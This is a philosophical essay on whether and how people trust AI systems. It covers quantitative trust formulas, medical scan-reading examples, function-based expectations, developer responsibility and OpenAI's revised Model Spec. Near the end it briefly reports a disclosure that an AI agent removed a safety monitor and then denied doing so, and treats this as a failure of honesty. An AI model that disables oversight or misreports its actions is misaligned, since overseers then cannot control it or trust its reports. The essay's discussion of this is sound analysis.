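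Reflective trust can go out of date, and this matters more for software than for people. Ferrario and colleagues point out that developers often retrain AI systems on new data, so a system may later give the same patient a different result. They suggest that a program that learns cannot be as trustworthy as one that does not, unless somebody sufficiently controls the learning. If the vendor updates the scan-reading program in March, the physician's belief about it may rest on test results for a version she no longer uses.

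### A formula for the intensity of trust

People say they trust one colleague more than another, but philosophers have written little about what "more" means here. Loi and colleagues propose a measure for a single act of reliance, in which a trustor relies on a trustee to achieve a particular goal and believes there is some chance of success. They count only the monitoring the trustor plans at the outset, and they measure it in money. Looking into someone's reputation before choosing them does not count, because the reliance has not started yet.

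In their example, Claire, a chief executive, wants her employees to complete an innovation project. She expects to gain $150,000 if they succeed and lose $100,000 if they fail. She estimates a 60 per cent chance of success without monitoring. She plans to spend $65,000 worth of working time on supervision, which raises her estimate to 86 per cent.

| Symbol | Meaning | Claire's figure |
|---|---|---|
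| G | Estimated gain if the trustee succeeds | $150,000 |
| L | Estimated loss if the trustee fails | $100,000 |
| m | Cost of the planned monitoring | $65,000 |
| p(m) | The trustor's confidence of success, given that much monitoring | 0.86 |
| S(m) | The "stakes", meaning the expected gain minus the expected loss | $115,000 |
| I(m) | The total of 1/S over all levels of monitoring from 0 up to m | 0.83 |
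| q | A number above 1 that sets how slowly trust falls as monitoring rises | 2 |
| t(m) | The intensity of trust, from just above 0 up to 1 | 0.55 |

The stakes come from the formula

S(m) = p(m) × G − (1 − p(m)) × L.

For Claire this is 0.86 × 150,000 − 0.14 × 100,000, or $115,000. The name is a little confusing, because "high stakes" usually means there is a lot to lose, but here a larger possible loss makes the stakes smaller.

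Two axioms connect the stakes and monitoring to trust. If the trustor's view of how reliable the trustee would be at each level of monitoring stays the same, more monitoring means less trust. If monitoring stays the same, higher stakes mean more trust. Many formulas would satisfy these axioms, so Loi and colleagues add an assumption about how fast trust falls. Each extra dollar of planned monitoring reduces trust by t^q divided by S(m), so it takes away more trust when the trustor expects to gain little. Claire's stakes without monitoring are $50,000, and her first $1,000 of supervision therefore lowers her trust by about 0.02. Setting trust at 1 when there is no monitoring, and adding up the reductions, gives

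t(m) = [1 + (q − 1) × I(m)]^(−1/(q − 1)), where I(m) = ∫₀ᵐ dx / S(x).

When q is 2, this simplifies to t = 1 / (1 + I). Claire's I is 0.83, so her trust is 1/1.83, or 0.55.

The formula separates trust from confidence. Claire is 86 per cent confident that the project will succeed, but much of that confidence comes from her plan to supervise it, and her trust in her employees is only 55 per cent of full trust. If she had thought them 80 per cent likely to succeed without supervision and still spent $65,000 on supervising them, the formula would give 66 per cent. Gambetta defines trust as a level of subjective probability, and his definition has no comparable way to subtract the confidence that comes from supervision.

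It is less clear that the formula *measures* trust. To estimate q, researchers have to ask Claire how much she would trust her employees at two very low levels of monitoring, so they need her own reports of trust before they can calculate anything. The value of q affects her result, which would be 0.43 if q were close to 1.

The formula also gives an odd result when there is no monitoring, because trust is then always 1 as long as the stakes are positive. Claire's stakes are positive whenever she puts the chance of success above 40 per cent. If she planned no supervision, she would count as trusting her employees fully whether she put the chance at 41 or 99 per cent. This conflicts with the axiom that higher stakes mean more trust when monitoring stays the same. Loi and colleagues choose the scale because they think full trust is trust without monitoring, but most people would say that Claire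 trusts her employees more at 99 per cent.

### Bob and the cost of checking

Ferrario (2025), in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, starts from three expectations people have when they rely on AI. Reliance should be *appropriate*, which in decision-making means that people follow the system when it is right and their own judgement when it is wrong. It should be *efficient*, so they don't waste time and effort. And it should be *calibrated*, meaning they rely on the system because of what it can actually do.

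Bob is a pulmonologist in a busy hospital who uses an AI system to tell whether chest X-rays show COVID-19. He follows the system when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong, so his reliance is appropriate. But he takes a very long time to decide. He studies the system's documentation and compares it with the latest research, interrupts other doctors on their rounds to ask for second opinions, and had a data engineer build him an interface that shows when the developers retrained the model. When his colleagues tease him, he answers that "you can never be too sure." They use the same system equally well with much less effort.

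Ferrario explains trust by comparing Bob with his colleagues. They all rely on the system equally well, but his colleagues do so more efficiently, and Ferrario identifies this efficiency with a high level of trust. Trust can rise because people monitor the system less or because they become more confident in it. In a hospital that requires certain checks, Bob's trust can therefore grow as he learns how well the system performs, even if he has to carry out every check. Time spent on the engineer's interface lowers his trust now, but what he learns from it may give him good reason to check less later.

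Calibration is needed because people can rely on a good system, with little checking, for bad reasons. Suppose one of Bob's colleagues never checks the system because she likes its manufacturer's logo, and the system happens to be excellent. She gets the right answers with little effort, but she would have done the same with a bad system. Ferrario defines trustworthiness as a capability that gives people reasons to rely on a system with high levels of trust, and reliance is calibrated when this capability causes it. He includes safety, robustness, fairness and transparency as well as accuracy. Calibration does not guarantee a right answer every time, since even a correctly assessed system will sometimes err.

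Ferrario stipulates that Bob and his colleagues rely on the system equally well, so Bob's extra work finds nothing that they miss. In a real hospital nobody could stipulate this, and whether Bob was wasting his time would depend on how often the system erred and what an error cost. A simple calculation with invented figures, not taken from any of these writers, shows how. Let p now be the system's error rate, d the chance that a check catches an error, L the loss from an error that gets through, and c the cost of a check. On average a check saves p × d × L, so it is worth making when

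p × d × L > c.

Suppose a check takes 5 minutes and catches 80 per cent of errors. If an error that gets through causes 500 minutes of extra work, checking is worthwhile only when the error rate is above 5 / (0.8 × 500), which is 0.0125, or one in 80. If the error does harm equivalent to 50,000 minutes of work, the threshold falls to 0.000125, or one in 8,000. With a system that errs once in 1,000 cases, a check would prevent an average loss of 0.4 minutes in the first case and 40 minutes in the second, so the five-minute check is worthwhile only in the second, although the system is equally accurate in both.

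Whether checking is worthwhile also depends on the kind of check. If Bob spends an hour on each X-ray and catches no more errors than he would in five minutes, his threshold at the higher loss is 0.0015, so the hour is not worth it when the error rate is one in 1,000. His colleagues could therefore be right not to read the documentation every time, but still wrong not to take a second look at the image.

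This rule is crude because it puts a missed illness and a wasted afternoon on the same scale and leaves out the harm done when a checker overrules a correct reading. It also requires an error rate, and a hospital would have to examine a great many cases to show that the rate was below one in 8,000. Still, unlike the levels of trust, the rule shows that a high level of trust is good only if the checks it saves were not worth making, which depends on the loss an error would cause as well as on the machine.

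Ferrario acknowledges that his account does not explain how people arrive at the probabilities it uses, and that nobody has yet tested the quantitative model systematically. He also expects that some philosophers will always prefer to model trust in AI on trust between people.

### Trusting a rope

Two people can spend the same effort monitoring something while having very different states of mind. In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, Nguyen describes a form of trust that is a state of mind, in which a person relies on something while putting its reliability out of mind. A climber can trust her rope in this way, and Nguyen trusts his online calendar when he goes to the events it lists without questioning them. This attitude is a disposition, so it comes in degrees and can survive an occasional doubt. He thinks people need it because their minds are too limited to question everything they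 depend on.

Nguyen trusts ordinary ground and thinks about other things while he walks on it. In a muddy field full of gopher holes, he examines the ground before each step. He may still have to put his weight on it, and so rely on it, but he does not trust it. He quotes a trail-running manual that tells runners not to trust wooden bridges and stiles. Runners often have to use them anyway, so the advice must be to pay attention while relying on them, not to stop relying on them.

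Nguyen accepts Baier's view that a readiness to feel betrayed is a sign of trust, and argues that people can feel betrayed by objects because they build the things they trust into their own thinking and acting. A climber whose rope fails may feel betrayed, as people do by their own shaking hands or failing memory. Nguyen is not suggesting that ropes deserve moral criticism. Goldberg argues instead that people who feel betrayed by a phone are really holding its designers to account. Nguyen replies that people also trust the ground, which nobody designed, and that a climber deciding whether to trust an old rope cares about its history of use, not the manufacturer's intentions.

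Nguyen is probably right that trust in an object can be a separate question from trust in its maker. His argument from betrayal is weaker. Someone who walks downstairs in the dark and finds one step fewer than they expected is also shocked, and surprise seems enough to explain it. The person crossing the muddy field is less shocked when the ground gives way because he was ready for it. Nguyen may therefore be describing a strong predictive expectation that has dropped out of conscious thought, with no normative expectation involved.

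Nguyen's account gives different answers from the intensity formula. Suppose a nervous passenger in a driverless taxi has no means of checking anything and worries throughout the ride. Under the formula, she trusts the taxi fully if she expects more good than harm from the ride, because she does no monitoring. On Nguyen's account, she does not trust it at all. A nurse who carries out every check on a hospital's list without wondering whether the machine might be wrong does trust it on Nguyen's account, because her attitude is unquestioning, but the checks cost money, which lowers her trust under the formula.

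Unquestioning trust can also be limited to certain contexts. Kearns (2022), in *Contextual Trust*, an undergraduate thesis, adapts Nguyen's idea so that a person trusts somebody to do something *in a context*. He lent his car to a friend who had got his licence in a suburb, and the friend drove the wrong way down a one-way street in San Francisco. Kearns still lets him drive alone near home but goes along when he wants to practise in the city. A physician could likewise stop questioning a program's readings of clear scans from adults but keep checking its readings of blurred ones. Separating cases this way would also improve the calculation about checking, because an average error rate may hide a small group of cases in which the program often fails.

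### Trusting a source of information

Alvarado (2023), in *What kind of trust does AI deserve, if any?*, restricts trust in AI by what the AI is trusted for, not by how much it is checked. *Epistemic trust*, a term taken from Torsten Wilholt, is trust given strictly because of the trustee's capacity to provide information or convey knowledge. Alvarado argues that this is the only kind of trust AI could deserve, because AI is above all a technology for expanding what people can know, as a bulldozer expands what they can do physically. Someone who trusts it in any other way may be confused about what it is. The physician should therefore not model her trust in the program on her trust in a drug or in a colleague who provides care.

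Unlike Ryan, Alvarado does not rule out trust in AI merely because AI is an artefact, but he does not conclude that people should trust it either. Even if the right question is whether a system is a good enough source of information, it remains open whether any system is.

The restriction is useful for a program that reads scans, because it means the physician should expect only information from the program. It fits other uses of AI less well. Ferrario mentions entertainment, social interaction and mental health support, and a lonely person who talks to a chatbot every evening may want company more than knowledge. Alvarado could reply that this trust is misplaced, but that would require an argument about companionship as well as information.

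Zanotti and colleagues object that a purely epistemic account can hardly distinguish trustworthy AI from AI that is merely reliable. If all that matters is whether a system provides good information, calling it reliable seems enough. Alvarado's account avoids attributing motives to machines, but under it "trust" means little more than "reliance on a source".

### Whether unmonitored reliance is still reliance

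The whole approach faces a similar difficulty if trust is, as the usual formula has it, reliance plus an extra factor. Durán and Pozzi, who accept the formula, classify Ferrario and colleagues' view as a "rational choice account", on which trusting AI means relying on it without monitoring it, with no normative or affective element. But the lack of monitoring does not seem to be the extra factor. Hardly anyone monitors a bedside lamp, and Durán and Pozzi think that people merely rely on lamps. It is hard to see why unmonitored reliance on a scan-reading program should be anything more than reliance.

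Ferrario can accept the objection that unmonitored reliance is still reliance, because he claims that trust is a property *of* reliance, not a different relation or reliance with something added. This property comes in different amounts, so everyone who relies also trusts to some degree. Saying that the physician relies on the program without checking tells us something about that reliance, just as calling a car fast tells us something about the car. In Nguyen's example of the muddy field, the man crossing it relies on the ground as fully as he does on a pavement, but he relies on it in an obviously different way.

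This reply shows that "mere reliance" covers very different conditions, but not that the difference between them is trust. A critic could accept everything Ferrario says about efficiency and calibration and still call it "unguarded reliance". Ferrario answers that even trust between people has no agreed definition, so borrowing one for machines also needs a justification. That is fair, but it still allows each side to keep using its own term.

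Hatherley's example of Stan the burglar is a harder test for this view than the lamp, because Stan relies on the homeowner to be out without checking further. Loi and colleagues can deny that he trusts her, because the kind of reliance they have in mind requires the trustor and trustee to share a goal, and she does not share his. They exclude the neighbours who set their clocks by Kant for the same reason. But this requirement is awkward for an account of trust in machines. It is natural to say that a radiologist shares the physician's goal of finding tumours. If the program shares it too, either the program has goals of its own or "its goal" is shorthand for what its designers made it to do.

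In 2025 Ferrario avoided this problem by using Goldberg's broader definition, under which people can rely on anything, including the tide. He also says that whenever we rely on someone we trust them to some degree. It seems to follow that Stan trusts the homeowner quite strongly. Ferrario could accept this or limit his account to machines, though he counts its application to people as one of its strengths. Anyone defending an account like this has to either accept that the burglar trusts the homeowner or explain what it means for a program to have a goal.

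### Neglect and fatigue

People fail to check a machine's output for many reasons besides confidence in it. A physician using an AI system may be too tired, forget, or not care. If trust means relying on a machine with little checking, all of these cases might count as trust, and a hospital could then raise its staff's trust in AI by overworking them.

The accounts lead to different answers, partly because they concern different things. The intensity formula uses planned monitoring, while simple trust is a willingness to go without control. Nguyen asks about a general disposition.

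| Why the physician does not check | Intensity formula | Simple trust | Unquestioning attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| She believes that the program rarely errs | Full trust | Yes | Yes, once she stops wondering about it |
| She planned to check but fell asleep | Less than full trust, because the plan counts | No | No, if she is normally disposed to question it |
| She wants a second reading but nobody is available | Full trust, if she expects more gain than loss | No | No |
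| She has never thought about whether it might be wrong | Full trust, if she expects more gain than loss | Yes | Yes |

So fatigue does not generally count as trust. A physician who nods off over a scan has not become willing to skip the check or changed her plan to do it. If she is tired every night and eventually stops planning to check, that does count as trust, because not checking has become her policy. Ferrario adds that reliance that demands too much time and effort can exhaust people until they no longer use the system well. Bob's thoroughness could therefore lead to the carelessness he is trying to avoid.

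Settled neglect is harder to exclude. Loi and colleagues accept that a relation of high trust can arise even if the trustor doesn't believe the trustee is highly trustworthy, for instance because close monitoring isn't feasible. They also describe a worker who ignores or forgets every correction. Supervising him would waste money, so his employer gives him simple tasks and leaves him alone because he is not trustworthy. If he began to respond to feedback, she would have a reason to monitor him more. They use the case to show that trustworthiness does not always give people a reason to monitor less. The case also shows that an outsider who saw only the lack of supervision could not tell whether the employer thought well of the worker.

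The same thing can happen to checks on machines. If the physician is so tired that a five-minute check catches only 20 per cent of errors instead of 80, the error rate above which checking is worthwhile rises from one in 8,000 to one in 2,000, at the higher loss. It then makes sense for her to stop checking a program that errs once in 4,000 cases. By the formula, she would now trust the program fully, although it is no more accurate than before and its patients are no safer.

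Reflective trust excludes most cases of this kind, because it requires a belief that the trustee's own properties are reasons not to check. Calibration also excludes them, since the tired physician fails to check the program because she is tired. A defender of the approach could therefore say that neglect is sometimes trust but never *justified* trust. This is probably the best answer available, and it means that the fact that people don't check a system cannot be evidence that it is trustworthy. The evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as the system's record.

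G and L in the formula are the trustor's own estimates, so the formula counts other people's losses only as far as the trustor cares about them. Loi and colleagues allow that a physician who cares about her patient gains when the patient recovers. But a hospital that cares only about its own budget may put the loss from a missed tumour at 500 minutes of staff time, when the patient would put it at 50,000. At an error rate of one in 1,000, the hospital would save money by dropping the five-minute check, while the patient would want to keep it.

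## The view that a machine can be held to its function while its makers answer for it

If the physician stops checking the program's readings and it misses a tumour, she will probably say that it was supposed to find tumours. Philip Nickel argues in *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that simple trust, as Ferrario and colleagues define it, doesn't account for this reaction. Simple trust is only a disposition not to check, so a physician whose trust turns out badly can blame only herself. Nickel thinks she can hold the program to a standard without supposing that it has duties, since those duties belong to the people who made it and put it to use.

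### What a thing is supposed to do

A grandfather clock that loses ten minutes a day is failing at its function. Its owner can say that it ought to keep better time even though she knows it will lose another ten minutes tomorrow, so she is not predicting what it will do. She isn't accusing anyone either, since its maker may have died long ago. Kant's neighbours, who told the time by his habits, could not have said the same of him, because telling them the time was not his function.

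In earlier work, from 2010, Nickel, Franssen and Kroes were sceptical about trustworthy technology. They divided theories of trust into those that treat it as a rational choice, which they thought no different in principle from judging something reliable, and those that attribute motives to the trustee. They then considered the most promising candidates for trust, including intelligent systems that interact with their users. Theories about motives were hard to apply even to these, so any workable idea of trustworthy technology would have to differ a good deal from trustworthiness between people. According to Durán and Pozzi, they also objected that rational-choice theories cannot explain why blame is appropriate after a malicious breach of trust, or anger after an incompetent one.

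Nickel (2011), in *Trust in Technological Systems*, proposed an account that avoids motives but keeps a normative expectation. To trust a device is to be willing to rely on it for something you value, while holding both that it is worth relying on and that you are entitled to its performance. Nickel uses "entitled" in neither of its usual philosophical senses, which are being entitled to a belief that nobody can fairly criticize you for holding, and being entitled to something another person must give you, such as winnings from a bet. Someone who saves a manuscript in the evening takes herself to be entitled to find the latest version in the morning. She plans around it, and if the file is missing she will be annoyed with the software, which goes beyond having held a false belief. Her entitlement does not by itself imply that anybody owes her the file. She may also have a claim against the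 manufacturer, but that would need a further argument.

For example, a gambler who bets on heads has no good reason to be angry with the coin when it lands tails, however much he has staked. But if a vending machine does not register the coin, he can reasonably be annoyed with the coin, because coins are meant for paying for things.

Nickel also offers a psychological argument, which is weaker. He says that a failed prediction should leave people puzzled, so those who get angry with a car that won't start must have done more than predict that it would. But he supports this with research on infants, who get angry as they try to master their physical surroundings. Infants presumably don't know what most objects are for, so frustration alone may be enough to make people angry. This objection doesn't affect the coin example, which concerns when anger is appropriate rather than what causes it.

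### Handing over a question

The 2022 account adds the idea of discretionary authority to these expectations. Clinicians use their own discretion to answer some questions that no rule settles in advance. In Nickel's example, a clinician must decide whether a fragile patient should have a particular intervention. She used to rely on a small amount of data and her own observations. Then her hospital adopts a system that analyses the patient's chart and biomarkers and displays a colour-coded risk score, and she begins to decide largely by the score. She has given the system discretionary authority over that question only.

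If she trusts the system, she gives it this authority because she predicts that its scores will be accurate enough and holds it to its function of picking out patients at risk. Nickel holds that trust requires this authority and both expectations. A clinician who follows the score only because she has no other option does not trust the system, and neither does one who expects it to work well but has no use for it.

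Handing over the question creates a moral obligation. Nickel calls the system "the object, but not the bearer" of this obligation, which falls on the people who develop and deploy the system. They must ensure, other things being equal, that it does its job without undercutting values such as fairness and well-being. They owe this to the clinician in particular because they invited her to transfer some of her authority. They also have the general duties that come with any new medical technology.

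Companies issue such invitations through product design as well as advertising. Nickel cites an article that advises managers and programmers to present an AI as a humanoid or a loyal pet, to help people trust it at first. Ryan thinks we should not speak of trusting machines, partly because attempts to make them seem human may confuse people about who is responsible. Nickel agrees that trust in AI can be wrongly anthropomorphic, but thinks developers take on commitments when they invite trust.

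It is less clear that the clinician's trust creates the obligation. Suppose one of her colleagues thinks the score is worthless but has to follow it because of hospital policy. The developers surely owe that colleague a working product too. They also owe one to the patients, who never had the authority that the clinician gave away. The developers' decision to offer the system for this use seems to explain the obligation better than anyone's trust in it. Trust may instead explain why the first clinician has a special complaint if the system fails, since she relied on somebody else's assurance to make a decision in her own name.

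To decide whether a clinician's trust in the system is well placed, Nickel suggests asking which question she is letting it answer, whether there are good reasons to let it, whether she has access to those reasons, and whether the system's authority stays within proper limits. The reasons can include evidence that the system makes fewer mistakes than she does, as well as practical benefits such as more consistent decisions among doctors on the same ward. Her trust would be unsound if managers were also using the system to compare doctors' performance, and she did not know this and would not have endorsed it.

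### Whether all trust in AI is trust in people

Margit Sutrop's view is simpler. In a 2019 article that *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence* cites, she treats trust in AI as nothing more than trust in the people who design, deploy and oversee it. On this view, when the physician says that she trusts the scan-reading program, she means that she trusts the company and the hospital. The advantage is that blame falls on someone who can answer for what happened.

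In 2011 Nickel rejected this way of explaining trust in devices. When he turns the key in his Honda, he relies on the ignition to fire. Honda's employees made the car and its ignition, but they do not make the ignition fire. He also held that we can trust something to perform in a certain way only if we could rely on it to do so. So his trust that the car will start is trust in the car, not in the employees.

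The argument shows that expecting the car to start is different from expecting Honda to have built it properly, but not that the first expectation is trust. Sutrop could answer that Nickel relies on the car to start and trusts the company to have built it well.

By 2022 Nickel had become more open to the idea that trust in a machine reduces to trust in its makers. He no longer insisted that people trust the machine itself, and sketched a version in which the physician trusts the developers *through* the program. She has never met them, but people often trust strangers. Someone who orders parcels while in quarantine may come to trust whoever delivers them, without knowing whether it is one person or several. Nickel also compares the physician to a listener who judges a composer from the music, though he admits that the analogy is imperfect. In *Trust in engineering*, he similarly describes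 engineers as people who "stand behind" the things we rely on directly.

One problem with the analogy is that a listener can learn a lot about a composer's skill from the music, while the physician cannot tell from a run of correct readings whether the developers were careful or lucky. Nickel himself points out that good developers can produce a bad application, and vice versa.

Duenser and Douglas (2023), in *Who to Trust, How and Why*, adopt the idea of a "duality of trust", in which people rely on a technology and trust its supplier. They also distinguish several types of trust, and use these to explain why someone might use a product from a company she distrusts. She may distrust the company because its values differ from hers, but still calculate that its product will benefit her, or trust the regulations it follows. Sutrop could explain many such cases by saying that we trust people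 for particular things. A physician, for example, might trust a company to write accurate software but not to keep patients' data private.

If the company goes bankrupt and the hospital keeps using the program, the program is still supposed to find tumours, although its developers can no longer answer for it. Sutrop could say that the physician now trusts the hospital, which has a duty to withdraw the program if it stops working. But "working" here means finding tumours, so the hospital's duty depends on a standard for the program. This is a good reason to think that function-based expectations do not reduce to expectations of people. It does not count against Sutrop's view of *moral* expectations, which Nickel could accept, since he also places every moral obligation on people.

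In *Is it possible to trust Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, Pepijn Al draws on Jones's work to argue that trust signals dependence, and that this signal gives a trustworthy person an extra reason to act. A good friend keeps your secret partly because you trusted her with it, so trust makes it less risky to depend on people. But trusting a car does not make it less likely to break down, and trusting YouTube's recommendations does not improve them. Al concludes that we rely on AI systems rather than trust them, and should direct our trust and blame at the people who develop and use these systems. Those people can respond, and blaming them may change what they do.

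Al accepts that people can trust animals and institutions, as long as these respond to that trust. By this standard, a hospital whose staff were indifferent to patients' trust would not be trustworthy even if it delivered perfect care. Patients might reasonably prefer that hospital to a responsive one that delivered worse care, so trustworthiness in Al's sense cannot be all they want.

The argument also proves less about trust in developers than it seems to. The people who wrote the scan-reading program do not know that this physician is relying on them tonight, so her trust cannot give them an additional reason to be careful. They can respond only to the general fact that physicians will rely on their product, and they have to do most of that before they sell it. The comparison with cars is weaker for chatbots. A user can type that she is going to act on the answer, which adds this information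 to the input and may change the output. Whether that counts as responding to her trust depends on what mental capacities such a response requires.

### Behaviour that the makers did not choose

Duenser and Douglas explain that developers do not explicitly write how a machine-learning system makes decisions. This depends on patterns in the system's training data, so unexpected behaviour is more likely than in other software. They say that such a system may be causally responsible for a decision but that its developers are ethically responsible.

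Suppose most of the tumour patients in the scan-reading program's training data came from one hospital, whose scanner printed a small mark in the corner of every image. The program learned to look for the mark. At a second hospital, where the scanner prints nothing, it misses obvious tumours. Nobody chose this behaviour or knew about it, but the program has still failed at its function. The function specifies what the program should achieve but not how, so the physician can hold the program to finding tumours without knowing anything about the rule it learned.

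She could have trusted the developers to try the program at a second hospital before selling it there and to tell buyers which scanners they had tested it with, though she could not sensibly have trusted them to choose the rule. That trial would probably have exposed the problem, so if the developers skipped it, they let her down.

The two views lead to different conclusions if the developers tested thoroughly and the program fails on a rare combination of features that no reasonable test would have included. On Sutrop's view, the physician's trust was well placed and nobody has broken it, although a patient has gone home with an untreated cancer. On Nickel's view, the physician had one expectation that the program failed to meet and another that the developers met. Nickel's view better describes what she needs to know, because she should stop using the program for such patients even if she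 still trusts the company.

Nickel does not say how demanding the developers' obligation is. He writes that they must "ensure" that the system carries out its function, which suggests that they answer for every failure. But he also speaks of "due care", which suggests a careful developer may not be to blame when the system fails. Bryson's proposal on liability is closer to the due care standard, since companies can avoid liability by proving that they took proper care. Even this standard can be strict for systems that learn. Their developers may be unable to foresee a particular failure, but they can foresee that some failures will occur, and due care includes looking for them after the sale.

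### What a general-purpose model is for

Everyone agrees on what a scan-reading program is for, but a general-purpose language model can write a poem, correct a computer program or answer a question about a cough, and it is hard to say which of these is its function. "Producing plausible text" is too weak a definition, because a fluent but wrong diagnosis would satisfy it. If the function were "doing what the user asks", refusing to help a poisoner would count as a malfunction.

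Sometimes the setting determines a model's function. If a hospital installs a model to summarize referral letters, that is its function there, and it fails if a summary includes an allergy the letter doesn't mention. But if the physician asks the same model for a diagnosis, she gives it authority over a question without any clear standard to hold it to. The hospital did not install it for diagnosis, and its developer may have said only that it is generally helpful.

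Some developers publish descriptions of how their models should behave, which might supply the missing standard. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec a "formal framework for model behavior". OpenAI revised it on 29 October 2026 and organized it around five values. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to understand human intentions and values to exercise "good judgment" where their instructions do not explicitly address a situation.

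Several of the values have names that could describe a person's character, but Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains them mostly in terms of conduct. The last two columns below are an interpretation and do not come from OpenAI.

| Value | How OpenAI explains it | What people could check | What the name might also suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness to human intent | Understanding what matters to people and helping them pursue it | Whether the model follows the instructions that apply | Loyalty |
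| Harm minimization | Respecting firm safety boundaries and accounting for foreseeable consequences | Whether it crosses a boundary | Little beyond behaviour |
| Honesty and transparency | Being truthful about what it knows, does and is uncertain about | Whether its reports match the facts | Unwillingness to deceive |
| Human agency | Strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act | Whether users understand their options better | Respect for people |
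| Care | Attending to the circumstances of those affected, following social and professional norms, and doing reliable work | Whether its work meets those norms | Concern for people's good |

"Care" is the most ambiguous of the five. It can mean taking care or caring about someone, and a surgeon can operate with great care on a patient she dislikes. OpenAI's explanation mainly requires taking care. A reader who thinks it means caring about someone will expect something like the goodwill that Baier thought essential to trust, and good work alone cannot justify that expectation.

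Earlier versions of the Spec used more language about character. One described the model's default style as "warm, empathetic, and helpful", according to OpenAI. The revision drops most of the detailed style guidance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, regrets that it also removes "kindness" and plays down "love humanity" and "be curious", which used to have whole sections. He objects that loving humanity is not a matter of style. He describes the five values as rules of action and contrasts them with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude.

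The shorter list is probably an improvement for someone who wants to hold a model to its function, because users can check whether a summary is accurate much more easily than whether the model that wrote it loves humanity. But people value good character partly because they expect it to produce good conduct in situations that nobody planned for, and rules of action cannot cover all of those. OpenAI responds by asking the model to use judgement. This resembles the discretion that a clinician hands over in Nickel's account, since both concern questions that rules do not settle in advance. People can assess judgement without knowing anyone's motives, as examiners do when they review a trainee's decisions. But they can assess it only case by case, and good judgement in the cases they have seen may not extend to a new one.

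The Spec also limits this discretion. Passages that Mowshowitz quotes warn against a model that "privately decides" what a person really wants. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that he may regret it, but it should not treat its prediction of his regret as a decision he has already made. This is a fairly precise standard for behaviour. A physician could hold a model to a similar one by expecting it to tell her when it disagrees and then leave the decision to her.

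A specification describes how a developer wants its models to behave, and a model can fall short of it. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. The Spec is therefore poor evidence for a predictive expectation about how the models will behave, but it can still support a normative expectation about how they should behave. Similarly, a clock is supposed to keep time even if its maker warns buyers that it runs slow, though the warning weakens a buyer's complaint against the maker.

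The developer's document should not set the whole standard. OpenAI writes the Spec and can rewrite it. In the October revision, OpenAI moved the principle that a model should control and communicate the side effects of its actions from the highest level of authority to one that users can override. Mowshowitz regretted this, though he reports a response from Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, that the change makes no practical difference. If the Spec alone determined what models were for, a company could turn a failure into correct behaviour by editing it. The same problem arose for the scan-reading program whose design left out the most common tumours. General-purpose models likewise need standards from outside the company, such as the professional norms that apply to the work people give them.

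According to Constantin, OpenAI disclosed the week before the revision that an agent it had developed had removed a safety monitor and later denied doing so. Under the Spec, models should be truthful about what they do, and a false denial fails that standard whatever was going on inside the agent. OpenAI can answer for the failure, and its customers can demand that it does. Calling the denial a lie adds a claim about the agent's beliefs and intentions, because a liar must believe that what she says is false and intend someone else to believe it.

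## The view that some machines are agents and can be trusted as such

Some philosophers think that accounts of trust should consider the possibility that a machine has beliefs and intentions. They hold that some machines are, or could become, agents, and that people could trust them as such. Karen Jones allowed for this in 1996, when she wrote that "only agents, natural or artificial, can be trusted". In the same passage, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, she said that a trustee needs a will, but she gave the term a "generous interpretation" that covers firms and government bodies.

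An agent in Jones's sense has a will of its own. Software developers use the word more loosely, for a program that works through a long task by itself and chooses each step after seeing the result of the last one. Many programs fit the developers' definition, but it is much less clear that any fit Jones's. Her example of firms does little to settle the question, because a firm employs people who can care that a customer is counting on them.

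### Intentions that come from the makers

The sociologist Bruno Latour treated a type of door key as an agent of a kind, because it changes what people do and so helps to bring about a result. Some houses in Berlin used the key in the first half of the twentieth century to make tenants lock the front door behind them. After unlocking the door, a tenant could not pull the key back out. He had to push it through the keyhole to the other side, where he could remove it only after locking the door again.

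In *Intentional machines* (2022), Starke and colleagues defend trust in medical AI by arguing that AI systems have "technically mediated intentions", which come from their developers. Trust in what they call a "weaker sense" depends on the intentions of the people who develop a system or check its quality, so the system does not have to be a fully independent agent.

Starke and Ienca (2022), in *Misplaced Trust and Distrust*, propose judging a system on three dimensions: reliability, competence and intentions. Reliability is whether the system works under the specified conditions, and competence is how well it does a particular task. The third dimension is whether the intentions that developers have built into the system are compatible with the user's.

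The third dimension can reveal problems that the other two miss. *Data over dialogue* (Hatherley, 2023) cites the worry that someone could program a clinical system to increase profits from certain drugs or tests without telling the doctors who use it. Such a system might run without faults and diagnose accurately, but still recommend more tests than patients need. A physician who asked what the vendor wanted from the system would know to look for this. But her question would be about the vendor's intentions, so she could ask it even if she thought machines have none.

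The Berlin key is also a poor example for showing that *some* machines are agents. It makes tenants lock the door, just as a speed bump makes drivers slow down and a high shelf keeps children away from the biscuits. If an object is an agent whenever it influences people as its designer intended, almost every designed object is one, and calling an AI system an agent tells us very little about it.

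In his thesis, Hatherley also replies to Starke and colleagues, who had criticized his earlier argument that AI cannot be trusted. They had pointed out that people talk about trusting bridges, cars and institutions, and that a word's meaning is, in most cases, its use. He answers that people often say "jealous" when they mean "envious", although jealousy is the fear of losing what you have and envy is wanting what someone else has. The example isn't ideal, because a word eventually gains a second sense if enough people use it that way. But he needs only the more modest point that one word can stand for two different attitudes, as Faulkner's two kinds of trust illustrate.

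Hatherley's reply about agency is stronger. Starke and colleagues took him to object that AI isn't human. He says his objection was that AI systems cannot be motivated by concern for anyone and cannot have obligations, and that the key's kind of agency provides neither. He adds that motives do not pass from makers to their products. A carpenter may build a dining table to impress his family, but the table has no wish to impress them. He concludes that users may trust the developers but merely rely on the system.

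This is a good argument against the idea that well-meaning developers make a well-meaning program, but it does not show that no program could have aims of its own. A table does nothing once the carpenter has finished it, whereas a trained AI system may behave in ways its developers did not choose. Such behaviour is also a problem for Starke and colleagues. If a system's intentions are the ones its developers gave it, a system that does what its developers were trying to prevent is not acting on its intentions. Mediated intentions therefore cannot explain the cases where people are most tempted to say that a machine has a will of its own.

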